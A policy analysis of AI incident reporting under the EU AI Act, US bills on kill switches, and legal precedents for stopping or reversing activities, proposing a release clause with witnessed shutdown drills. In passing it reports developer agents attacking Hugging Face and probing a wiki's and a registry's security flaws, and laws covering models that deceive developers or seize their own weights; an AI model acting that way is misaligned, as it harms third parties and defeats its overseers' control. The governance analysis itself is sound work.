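The shortest reporting period applies to irreversible damage to infrastructure, which may take the longest to establish. If an AI system at a waterworks adds too much of a chemical, engineers might need a week of tests to learn whether they can save the filters. By the time they learn that they can't, the deadline will have passed five days earlier, though the infrastructure clause would never have required a report if the filters could be saved. The provider could argue that the period starts only when it knows the damage is irreversible, because until then it is not aware of an incident that meets the definition. That reading is plausible, but it would give providers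 a reason to investigate slowly.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) deals with this problem by advising providers to submit an initial report if they still don't know after two days. Article 73 states only that a provider "may" submit an incomplete report first, so a company could argue that the Commission is turning an option into a duty. The advice is still sensible, because the provider can later report that the damage proved repairable, and the authority can warn other waterworks in the meantime.

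A deployer must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours. If the two-day reporting deadline runs from the deployer's discovery, the provider may have only one day left to report.

The European Commission published the draft on September 26, 2025, eight weeks after the Act's deadline for issuing guidance, and took comments until November 7, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). It does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. Providers of high-risk systems have little to report yet, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules.

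### How the Commission interprets "irreversible"

The draft guidance confirms that a disruption must be irreversible as well as serious, and lists factors to consider:

- whether someone must rebuild physical infrastructure, or replace specialised equipment that is not readily available
- contamination of water, soil or air
- the loss of essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct
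- the permanent loss of a critical point in a network, such as a power substation, if repair or replacement would take years
- the loss of a satellite that would normally take years to replace

Some of these factors concern damage that people could repair after several years, so the Commission does not require repair to be impossible. That is reasonable because a country can eventually rebuild almost any substation, so a strict reading would leave the infrastructure clause covering almost nothing.

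However, another part of the draft would make the clause irrelevant to most AI in critical infrastructure. Under Article 73(9), some providers have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because equivalent EU laws already require them to report other incidents. The Commission applies this exemption to AI in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It relies on two directives:

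- The Critical Entities Resilience Directive gives operators 24 hours to report an incident that significantly disrupts an essential service or could do so.
- NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that notification.

Neither directive requires the disruption to be irreversible. NIS2 even covers incidents that are merely capable of causing severe disruption.

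Under the Commission's reading of the AI Act, a provider would not have to report that its AI system had wrecked a power station, but would have to report that the system had systematically cut off electricity to poorer districts, because that would breach the right to non-discrimination.

This reading is open to challenge because Article 73(9) exempts providers that are themselves subject to equivalent reporting laws, and a software company that sells to power stations may not be. The power station's operator would report its own outage, but the software company may be the only one that knows ten other stations run the same faulty version. The draft is also inconsistent, because elsewhere it advises providers to treat an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act.

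### A blackout, lost records, a broken turbine and leaked weights

The following cases ignore this exemption and assume that the rules for high-risk systems already apply.

If an AI system that balances a regional grid makes a bad forecast and 400,000 homes lose power for six hours, the disruption is serious under the draft because it interrupts social and economic life. It is better read as reversible, because it ended when the power returned. An authority could call it irreversible because nobody can give back the lost hours or the cancelled operations, but every disruption would be irreversible in that sense, so the word would add nothing to the definition.

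The provider might still have to report the blackout because of its effects. It would have ten days to report if a patient died when a home ventilator stopped, and 15 days if a pharmacy's vaccines spoiled and the loss counted as serious harm to property. Without such harm, it would not have to report the blackout or carry out the duties that follow a report, such as investigating the causes and informing the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect the evidence.

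**Destroyed records without a backup.** An AI agent deletes the only copy of a hospital's patient records. This closely matches one of the Commission's factors. The provider could object that Article 3(49) requires an irreversible *disruption*, not an irreversible loss, and that the hospital reopened the next morning. The wording gives this objection some support, but a hospital that no longer knows its patients' allergies is hardly operating as before. Partial recovery is harder to judge because the draft does not specify how much must remain missing. For example, staff might reconstruct 70% of the records from laboratories and pharmacies over three months.

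Suppose a faulty control system makes a power station's turbine spin too fast and destroys it, and a replacement will take 14 months. The turbine is specialised and not readily available, which points towards irreversibility. The provider would reply that the Commission mentions waits of *years* for substations and satellites, and that a station running again after 14 months has recovered. An authority arguing that the disruption is irreversible probably has the better case, because the draft lists factors to weigh, and a single one may be enough. But if other stations made up the lost electricity, there might be no serious disruption, and the provider would then have 15 days to report serious harm to property.

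If the power station had kept a spare turbine, it might have restarted within three weeks, and the same fault would probably not have caused an irreversible disruption. Similarly, a hospital with a good backup could restore its records by the evening, and the provider might not have to report a fault that could ruin a hospital without a good backup. Companies should have every reason to keep spares and backups, but an authority needs to know about the fault whether or not they do.

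**Leaked weights.** A thief copies a developer's weights and publishes them. This is the least reversible of these events because nobody can retrieve all the copies, but it probably becomes a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms, such as a death. A report would then come too late to serve as a warning. The leak itself does not disrupt critical infrastructure. The best argument for reporting it is that the weights are property and the leak has permanently destroyed much of their commercial value. Under the draft, however, damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the developer can still run its model.

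*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for concentrating on single systems and single failures. It cites the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and cut the value of shares by almost a trillion dollars within minutes. Prices recovered most of their losses the same day, so under the infrastructure clause the crash would probably have been serious but not irreversible. The clause also deals poorly with repeated disruptions. Ten six-hour blackouts in one year could force a factory to close permanently, even though engineers restored the power each time.

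### Reports about general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it sets no number of days. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets deadlines. According to BCLP's *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice*, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Theft of model weights would normally count as such a breach, so the Code covers a case that the definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49) probably misses.

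OpenAI, which signed the Code, reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

A less damaging incident shows how uncertain the boundary is. Between May 11 and July 2, 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a noticeboard. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that independent researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which tried to exploit the site's security flaws. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a training company's blog post, checks the incident against Article 3(49) and finds no clear match. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and serious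 harm to property was hard to see. The edits were probably reversible, since wikis normally keep earlier versions of their pages.

OpenAI may not have reported this incident. ABC Color and Hennis both understood a Commission spokesperson to have confirmed a report about the wiki. But the statement ABC Color quotes refers only to "an incident report", and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* later stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack and not the wiki. Euractiv's account is more convincing because it distinguishes between the incidents. It adds that OpenAI filed no report about RubyGems, a software registry that outside researchers say its agents targeted in May. OpenAI said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit vulnerabilities there.

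The Code says that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which is meant to make cautious companies more willing to report. Hennis also points out that signatories must take "near misses" into account when they reassess their risks, but need not report them. A blackout that engineers repaired in time could be a near miss, so the company would have to consider it, but the AI Office might never hear of it.

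### Definitions based on thresholds and events

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works on economic policy, avoids some of these problems by using two levels. Its 2024 paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* classes any AI-related disruption of critical infrastructure as an "AI incident" and a serious and irreversible one as a "serious AI incident". The six-hour blackout would count at the lower level. These definitions help people record incidents consistently but do not oblige anyone to report them.

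American legislators have mostly not defined serious incidents by whether the damage can be repaired. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of certain events, including the theft of model weights, if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act took a similar approach, but the final act is closer to SB 53, so its definition is probably narrower than the June version's.

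SB 53 changed in the same direction. The July 2025 version counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The version Newsom signed in September counts such access only if it results in death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

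H.R. 9917 goes further than SB 53 on models that misbehave. Its definition of loss of control includes a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights while pursuing a goal nobody intended. That clause does not cover a person stealing the weights.

The table shows how each definition applies to two of the cases, assuming that the blackout cost $150 million but hurt nobody, and that nobody has yet misused the stolen weights.

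| Law or text | Deadline | Six-hour blackout | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(49) (enacted) | 2, 10 or 15 days for high-risk systems | Not under the infrastructure clause | Probably not |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Not under the infrastructure deadline | Yes, if the breach is serious |
| NIS2 (enacted) | Early warning within 24 hours | Yes, by the grid operator | Only if the law covers the developer and the effects could be severe |
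| OECD (no legal force) | None | Incident, but not a serious one | Probably not |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 72 hours | Only if it shows a greater risk of critical harm | Yes, if the theft increases that risk |
| RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | 72 hours | Only if it shows a greater risk of critical harm | Yes, if the theft shows an increase in that risk |
| SB 53 (enacted) | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | Probably not | No |
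| H.R. 9917 (bill) | 15 days | Yes, if a covered system caused it unintentionally | Only if the model took them itself |

A financial threshold doesn't remove the timing problem, because it may take weeks to add up the cost of a blackout. It can also miss a small but permanent loss. If an AI agent destroyed a town's only register of births, some people could never prove their parentage again, but the damage might come to $2 million, far below H.R. 9917's $100 million threshold. The AI Act's infrastructure clause might cover that case.

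A list of events works better as an early warning, because a developer can usually recognise a theft of model weights before anyone has misused them and without predicting whether the eventual harm will be permanent. The EU could combine the two approaches by adding such events to Article 3(49) and requiring a report of any serious disruption within 15 days, while keeping the two-day deadline for disruptions that are, or may be, irreversible.

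### Irreversibility before any harm occurs

Irreversibility is easier to use when regulators are deciding which risks deserve precautions, because they can work with estimates. Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add new uses of AI to the high-risk list in Annex III, within the areas that the list already covers. The risk from a new use must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The criteria for judging this, in Article 7(2), include how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome of using the system, given the technical means available.

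Under that criterion, the Commission may not treat an outcome as easily reversible if it has an adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, an electricity company might use AI to decide which households to disconnect for unpaid bills. The company could reconnect a household within six hours of discovering a mistake, but if someone had fallen ill in the cold, the Commission could not count the outcome as easily reversible under Article 7(2). Under the infrastructure clause of Article 3(49), however, a six-hour blackout counts as reversible even if it made people ill, and the provider would have to report it only if the illness was serious.

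Reversibility is one of several criteria and is not decisive on its own. If the Commission added the disconnection system to Annex III, the provider would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including giving overseers a way to stop the system.

The Code of Practice applies a similar idea to general-purpose models. Under its safety chapter, one feature that can make a risk systemic is that the resulting harm would be permanent or take extraordinary effort to repair. Other features include how quickly the harm develops and whether it could set off other risks. Signatories use these features to identify which risks they must analyse, in addition to a set they must always consider. As BCLP notes, they must also send the AI Office a report on those risks and their mitigations before placing the model on the market.

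The Act's concept of systemic risk is also broader than its definition of a serious incident. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* contrasts the definition's infrastructure clause, which covers serious and irreversible disruption, with the language on systemic risk, which includes "major accidents". The recitals also mention disruptions of critical sectors, without requiring them to be irreversible. A developer may therefore have to reduce the risk that its model will cause a blackout, even if it would not have to report the blackout once power was restored.

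## Where does other law already require a way to stop or reverse an activity?

Laws in several other fields already require companies to be able to stop or reverse what they do. In the EU, trading firms must be able to cancel all their pending orders immediately, and the Data Act requires a stop function in some self-executing contracts. Both rules require a shutdown capability, whereas French nuclear waste law and the EU directive on genetically modified organisms work more like release conditions, because an operator has to satisfy an authority before each major step.

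### Cancelling every order at once

In algorithmic trading, a computer decides at least one detail of an order to buy or sell, such as its price or timing. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), an investment firm that trades this way must be able to cancel some or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. The regulation, which has applied since January 2018, calls this "kill functionality". ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any subset of them, though the firm does not need one button connected to all its systems.

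The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so it can stop one faulty algorithm while the others keep trading. Anthropic had no comparable ability in June 2026, when it could not tell foreign users from American ones and suspended two models for everyone.

Other articles require a firm to have a written policy on using the function and to ensure that its compliance staff can always reach the people who operate it. The firm must be able to shut an algorithm down "without creating disorderly trading conditions", and it must test these arrangements every year. Before deploying an algorithm, it must set limits on the number and value of orders. If an algorithm repeats its strategy more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee switches it back on.

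The firm does most of the checking itself. Its risk managers write a validation report each year, its internal auditors review it, and its senior managers approve it. National regulators supervise the firms, and under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, they can fine a firm up to 10% of its annual turnover for a breach.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a trading venue to be able to cancel a member's orders when the member cannot do so for technical reasons, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended trading. A regulator can therefore have a firm's orders cancelled even if the firm's own systems have failed.

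Regulators have published more about the controls around this function than about the function itself. In FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the UK's financial regulator examined ten firms under the British version of the rules. The firms introduced algorithms slowly, often starting with small pilot trades, and all had adequate controls for blocking bad orders before they reached the market. But some had left parts of the rules out of their self-assessments, and some tested their algorithms against too few market conditions. The regulator required two firms to attest formally that they would make progress, according to FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Across the EU, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) found that most firms used such blocking controls but their practices were "not always robust". Neither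 regulator reported how quickly firms could cancel their orders in a real emergency.

Under ESMA's briefing, firms that use someone else's algorithm should also be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent or help. Article 14 of the AI Act similarly provides for the business using a high-risk system to be able to stop it. ESMA notes that trading algorithms are not currently on the Act's high-risk list, even if they use AI, so the duty to be able to stop them comes from financial law.

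### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The United States had a related rule before the EU did. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed pre-set financial limits. A broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The rule does not explicitly require a function that cancels all orders at once.

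Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had been subject to the rule for a year when its order system failed on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market but missed the eighth. That server still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched on that function. An engineer's change in 2005 had also stopped the function from detecting when it had completed an order.

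When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff could see the firm building up a huge position, but their monitoring tool could not block orders and they had no instructions on when to disconnect. They tried to repair the system while it was still trading. One attempt removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too.

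Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders and lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy. If the trades came at a steady rate, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have prevented almost 90% of them.

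But stopping would not have reversed the trades Knight had already made. The EU's cancellation duty has the same limit because it covers only unexecuted orders. A firm that cancels all of these still owns whatever its algorithm has bought and has to sell it at the market price.

Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm complied. They did not consider what would happen if the system that sent the orders malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when another part of the firm accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. A yearly self-assessment can easily overlook the lack of a stop procedure, because a firm will not test for a failure it has not imagined.

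Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. According to the SEC (2013), this was the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which had already given every other firm a strong reason to prepare. An AI developer may have less reason to prepare if its model mainly harms other people, so legal penalties would matter more.

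### A hundred years of reversibility

France plans to bury its most dangerous radioactive waste in Cigéo, a repository deep underground near the village of Bure. CEPN, a French research centre on radiation protection, traces the idea of a reversible repository to a 1991 law and says a law of June 28, 2006 strengthened it. The 2006 law made reversibility a condition of authorising deep disposal but left Parliament to settle the details later.

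A French law of July 25, 2016 requires a repository for radioactive waste to be reversible. The text, published by the Assemblée nationale, defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages, or to reassess earlier choices and manage the waste differently. The operator must achieve this through gradual construction, adaptable design and flexible operation.

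Reversibility is broader than retrievability, which is the ability to take the waste out again. Laponche (2024), a critic of the project, distinguishes the two in the title *CIGEO Réversibilité et récupérabilité*. A future government could reverse the policy without retrieving anything if it left the existing waste in place but decided against digging more tunnels. The law also requires the operator to be able to retrieve packages of waste, but only for a period that fits its plans for operating and closing the site.

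The authorisation must set a minimum period of reversibility, which cannot be shorter than 100 years. Final closure needs a separate act of Parliament. Before full operation, the site must go through an industrial pilot phase, which Raison (2016), reporting for the Senate committee that approved the bill, lists among the bill's main elements. During this phase, every package must remain easy to retrieve, and the operator must test retrieval. The safety authority cannot authorise full operation if the repository does not guarantee reversibility as the law requires.

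In January 2023, Andra, the national waste agency, applied for permission to create the repository. The nuclear safety authority and an independent evaluation commission have since delivered the opinion and report that the law requires, according to an Assemblée nationale hearing. Once the site is running, its reversibility must be reviewed at least every five years.

Meuse nature environnement, a local environmental association, and others challenged the law (Conseil constitutionnel, *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC du 27 octobre 2023*, 2023). They argued that later generations would be unable to reverse the decision because the law guarantees nothing after the first century (Soulier Avocats, *Conformité du stockage des déchets radioactifs à la Constitution*). The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the law. According to a summary by AHJUCAF (2023), an association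 of French-speaking supreme courts, the court treated reversibility as one of several guarantees that protect future generations.

In a submission to a public debate, a group at the Université de Pau et des Pays de l'Adour (2026) objects that judges may have no objective criteria for deciding whether something is reversible, which would make the principle almost impossible to enforce in court. This is a fair criticism of the general definition, since almost any design is adaptable to some extent. It is less convincing for the specific requirements, because an inspector can check whether a retrieval test succeeded or whether the authorisation guarantees at least 100 years of reversibility.

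Nobody knows yet whether reversibility will work at Cigéo, because the site has not received any waste. Stocamine, an older French site for toxic chemical waste in Alsace, gives some reason for doubt. The authorities approved it in 1997 as a reversible store in a former potash mine. After a fire in 2002 and the gradual movement of the surrounding salt, workers removed only a small part of the roughly 44,000 tonnes stored there, and the government decided to seal in the rest. Removing the waste had become slower, more dangerous and more expensive each year. The Cigéo law's retrieval tests are therefore more valuable than a promise of reversibility in a permit.

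### Releasing something that can reproduce

The EU's Directive 2001/18/EC covers the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms, which is a closer parallel to publishing an AI model's weights. A modified plant can spread its genes beyond the site where it was released. The directive's preamble recognises that "the effects of such releases on the environment may be irreversible", so most of its safeguards apply before or during the release.

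Under the directive's "step-by-step" principle, a developer gradually reduces containment and increases the scale of release, and moves to the next step only if its evaluation of the earlier ones shows that this is safe. A modified maize plant, for example, might go from a greenhouse to a small, isolated field and then to larger trials before farmers can buy the seed.

For a field trial, the developer must send the national authority a risk assessment, a monitoring plan and information on how it would control the organism, repair damage and respond to an emergency. The authority normally has 90 days to decide, and the trial cannot begin without its written consent. If new information about a risk emerges, the developer must immediately take protective measures, and the authority can order the developer to change, suspend or end the trial.

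Selling the organism requires another consent, which lasts at most ten years. To renew it, the company must report its monitoring results, so an authority can review the product again without having to prove that it is dangerous. A separate EU regulation on modified food and feed, which covers many crops, also limits authorisations to ten years.

A country that obtains new evidence of a risk can provisionally restrict or ban the organism on its territory before the EU decides. If the risk is severe, the country must take emergency measures, such as suspending sales, and inform the public. National authorities carry out inspections and set penalties. If someone releases an organism without authorisation, the country must ensure that the release ends and, if necessary, that the damage is repaired.

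None of these measures makes a plant stop growing. When a consent expires or an authority suspends it, the company loses the right to sell seed, but seeds already in the soil can still germinate. Cleaning up is sometimes possible if the release is small and recent. In early 2019, Bayer had farmers in France and Germany dig up thousands of hectares of oilseed rape after tests found that seed it had sold contained traces of a modified variety not authorised for cultivation in the EU. The company could trace the seed to particular farms, and the farmers could find the plants in their own fields. A wild population that had been spreading for ten years could not be traced or found this way.

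This case shows that the rules can help limit an accident, but it doesn't show that they could reverse a harmful release. The staged approach is best judged by what it prevents, which is hard to measure because nobody can observe releases that never happened.

### A stop function in smart contracts

A smart contract is a computer program that carries out an agreement automatically, usually on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. It might give a garage access to a car's repair data whenever the garage pays a fee. Once the program is on a blockchain, it can be very hard to change, so a fault may keep repeating.

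Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, requires "safe termination and interruption", but only for smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. There must be a way to stop such a contract from continuing to execute transactions, and the contract must include internal functions that can reset it or instruct it to stop. It must also be possible to archive the contract's code and records after a shutdown, so that someone can later check what it did. These duties do not cover most uses of blockchains, such as trading cryptocurrency.

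The vendor of the application, or a business that deploys such contracts for others, checks its own compliance and signs an EU declaration of conformity. National authorities enforce the rule and can impose penalties that each country sets. The duty has applied only since September 12, 2025, and there is little evidence of how well it works.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing Article 36 as part of a Digital Omnibus on data rules. It wanted to simplify the law and remove requirements that it believed created legal uncertainty and could discourage new business models. The separate Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026, did not repeal the article. By early December 2026, there was no clear sign that the European Parliament and the Council had adopted the repeal. If they adopt it, the EU will have removed its most direct legal requirement for an off switch inside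 software before anyone could learn much from it.

Even if Article 36 survives, its method would not work for open-weight models. All the computers that run a smart contract follow the same code, so a stop instruction affects every one of them. Someone who removes the stop function creates a new contract, and the old one can still be stopped. A downloaded copy of a model runs independently of other computers, so a stop instruction sent elsewhere would not affect it.

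### What carries over to AI models

Tested stop procedures carry over best to AI, at least for hosted models. Like a trading firm, a developer sends its output through systems it controls, so it can name the people who may stop a model, decide in advance when they should act, and practise stopping it. Knight's experience suggests that these drills should include a fault nobody has diagnosed, because staff who look for the cause first may lose the time in which stopping would help. Someone outside the company should probably check the results of the drills. Tracing every request, as the trading rules require for orders, would also be useful, because a developer that knows which customer or agent sent a request can cut off that one without cutting off the others.

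Staged permission could also work for AI models. A developer could give a model to a few testers, then to vetted companies and then to the public, with an evaluation between each stage, much as field trials come before the sale of seed. Publishing the weights is a much larger step than the earlier stages, because the developer can cut off ten thousand users of a hosted model but may not be able to stop even the first person who downloads the weights. Any evaluation that matters must therefore take place before the weights are published.

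The French law sets how long reversal must remain possible, while the directive on modified organisms sets how long a permission lasts before the company must justify it again. Both kinds of time limit could apply to a hosted model. For published weights, an expiry date on the permission could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but existing copies would still work.

Nuclear waste law relies on a physical site, which has no equivalent for most AI models. Inspectors at Cigéo will be able to count the waste packages, and nobody can copy them. A large data centre is also a physical site, but a model can move between data centres in hours, and someone may keep a copy elsewhere. The law also relies on a single operator, Andra, a public agency that France can expect to supervise for generations. A model may have one developer, several cloud hosts and thousands of businesses running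 their own copies, and the developer may go bankrupt while the copies remain in use.

Radioactive waste also changes slowly enough for a review every five years. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and roughly fifteen such intervals would pass between two reviews. A ten-year consent would suit AI even less. An AI law with similar reviews and consents would need to set their periods in months, and authorities would have to work much faster than they do for seeds or nuclear waste.

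## Could the law make reversibility a condition of releasing an AI model?

A legislature could require developers to prove, before they release a model, that they could recall it. No enacted AI law in the United States or the EU appears to require this. The AI Act comes closest, because the provider of a high-risk system will have to show that its users can stop it, though not that the provider could recall every copy. A recall condition would work well for hosted models, but the developer of an open-weight model could never meet it. A law would therefore have to ban open-weight releases or apply a different test, such as whether a release would be acceptable even if nobody could undo it.

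### How close existing law comes

Before a high-risk system goes on the EU market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's design requirements. These include the stop function in Article 14, so from December 2027 the provider of a hiring tool will need evidence that a recruiter can halt it safely. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself. The Act does not require a drill, and the duty to withdraw or recall a faulty system is not one of the design requirements. A provider could therefore pass without ever trying to recall a system from all its customers.

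The EU AI Act does not require a conformity assessment for general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the voluntary Code of Practice mentions staged access as one way to do so. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. That part of the order does not authorise a mandatory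 licence or approval before release, although Congress could create one by statute.

The 30 days are a maximum, not a waiting period, and the government gets no veto, as Tech Times explains in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). An early draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Lawyers disagree slightly about how voluntary the final version is. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary in form but stresses the institutions it builds. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* suggests that the administration wanted much the same result as mandatory approval. That reading became more plausible ten days later, when the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5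 gave every developer a reason to stay on good terms with officials.

However, the review measures how dangerous a model is, not whether its developer could withdraw it. A developer could complete the review and publish the weights the following week.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would make large companies maintain a shutdown capability, but it would require CISA to verify only that a company had carried out an emergency order. A company could therefore run its model for years before anyone outside checked the shutdown mechanism. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would have the Secretary of Energy recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements for advanced AI after a programme of tests, including tests of whether a system can copy itself. Congress would then have to decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

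California may move sooner. On September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom ordered officials to convene experts on several possible changes to state law, including a "kill switch" whose effectiveness an independent organisation would continually verify (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026). The order doesn't yet require companies to install anything, and it gave the experts until November 16 to make recommendations (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). No such requirement appears to have become law by early December. If legislators adopted the idea, they could make the first verification a release condition by requiring it before launch.

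The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has argued that the Fable 5 suspension showed that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent standard for using it, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Making reversibility a condition of release would address part of his criticism, because the developer would know the standard before anyone had built a business on the model.

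### What a developer could have to show

The most direct evidence of reversibility would be a shutdown drill observed by an independent witness. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an article for the Georgetown research centre CSET, explains that a shutdown can be as narrow as blocking one internet address or as broad as disconnecting a data centre, and that different incidents need different measures. Whoever gives the shutdown order has to know where the incident comes from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked.

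A good drill would test each of these. The assessor might report suspicious activity without naming the account, and see whether the developer can find that account and cut off only that one. The assessor could then say the activity has spread and ask for a complete stop. Stopping the live service would disrupt real users, so the developer could use a separate copy for most drills and occasionally test the real servers during planned maintenance. Some companies might accept this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC in September that society might eventually want rules on mandatory kill switches, according to *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*.

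Staged release would add evidence from real use. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way, expanding access from roughly 50 organisations to 200 on the day Trump signed his order. A law could require a review before each expansion, covering the incidents so far, how quickly the developer traced them and whether its corrections worked. The authority would need the power to hold a model at its current stage, or the developer could expand access despite a bad review.

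A third condition would protect users by requiring a tested fallback for essential services. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* criticizes the Fable 5 order for cutting off the UK without warning. A developer can't know everything its customers do with a model, so the duty would work only for customers that had told the developer they provide essential services.

The law could also require developers to provide financial security, such as insurance, a bank guarantee or money set aside, so that victims receive compensation even if the developer goes bankrupt. If the amount depended on how long a withdrawal would take, developers would have a financial reason to make withdrawal faster. But insurers have very little experience of losses from advanced AI, so their premiums for rare disasters might be little more than guesses.

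Most of these conditions would achieve little for published weights, so the law would have to require stronger evidence of safety before release than it would for a hosted model. The developer's evidence would also have to cover versions modified by other people. The EU demands most of its evidence about genetically modified crops before anyone sows them for the same reason.

### A model clause

A short clause could combine these conditions:

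1. This section applies to any model whose capabilities reach a danger threshold that the authority has published.
2. Before each wider stage of release, the developer must show the authority that:
   - in a drill that an independent assessor designed and witnessed, it cut off a single user and then stopped the whole model, each within one hour;
   - it has corrected every serious fault that an earlier stage revealed;
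   - essential services that use the model have tested a fallback; and
   - it has security for the harm the model could foreseeably cause before all users stop.
3. An organisation that will hold its own copy must take part in the drill and show that it can disable the copy within 24 hours.
4. Paragraph 2 does not apply to publishing weights. A developer may publish them only if it shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that the risk would be acceptable even if nobody could ever withdraw the model or its derivatives. It does not have to show this if equally capable weights are already public.
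5. The authority must decide within 30 days. If it does not, the developer may proceed under paragraph 2, or ask a court to allow publication under paragraph 4. A developer may also appeal a refusal. The court must rule within 30 days.

Suppose a general-purpose model summarises patient records for clinics and is also good enough at finding software flaws to reach the threshold. The developer wants to offer it to the public as a hosted service, after trials with 20 testers and then 200 vetted organisations. As a test, the assessor reports at 3 a.m. one Sunday that someone is misusing the service. The staff on duty take 20 minutes to find and cut off the simulated attacker and another 50 to stop the model, and the developer passes this part. The clinics then work with an earlier version for a day and find it can't read one type of laboratory report, so the developer has to fix that version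 before applying. If the developer applies on March 1 and has no answer by March 31, it may go ahead with the release.

Disabling a model is harder when a hospital keeps it on its own servers, because a connection that let the developer disable the copy remotely could also give attackers a route into servers the hospital isolates to protect its patients. Paragraph 3 therefore lets the hospital disable its own copy. During the drill, its staff might find a second copy on a forgotten test server, the sort of problem a written plan would not reveal. With 400 hospitals, the assessor could test a random sample, but the clause would need an amendment because, as drafted, it would require all of them to take part.

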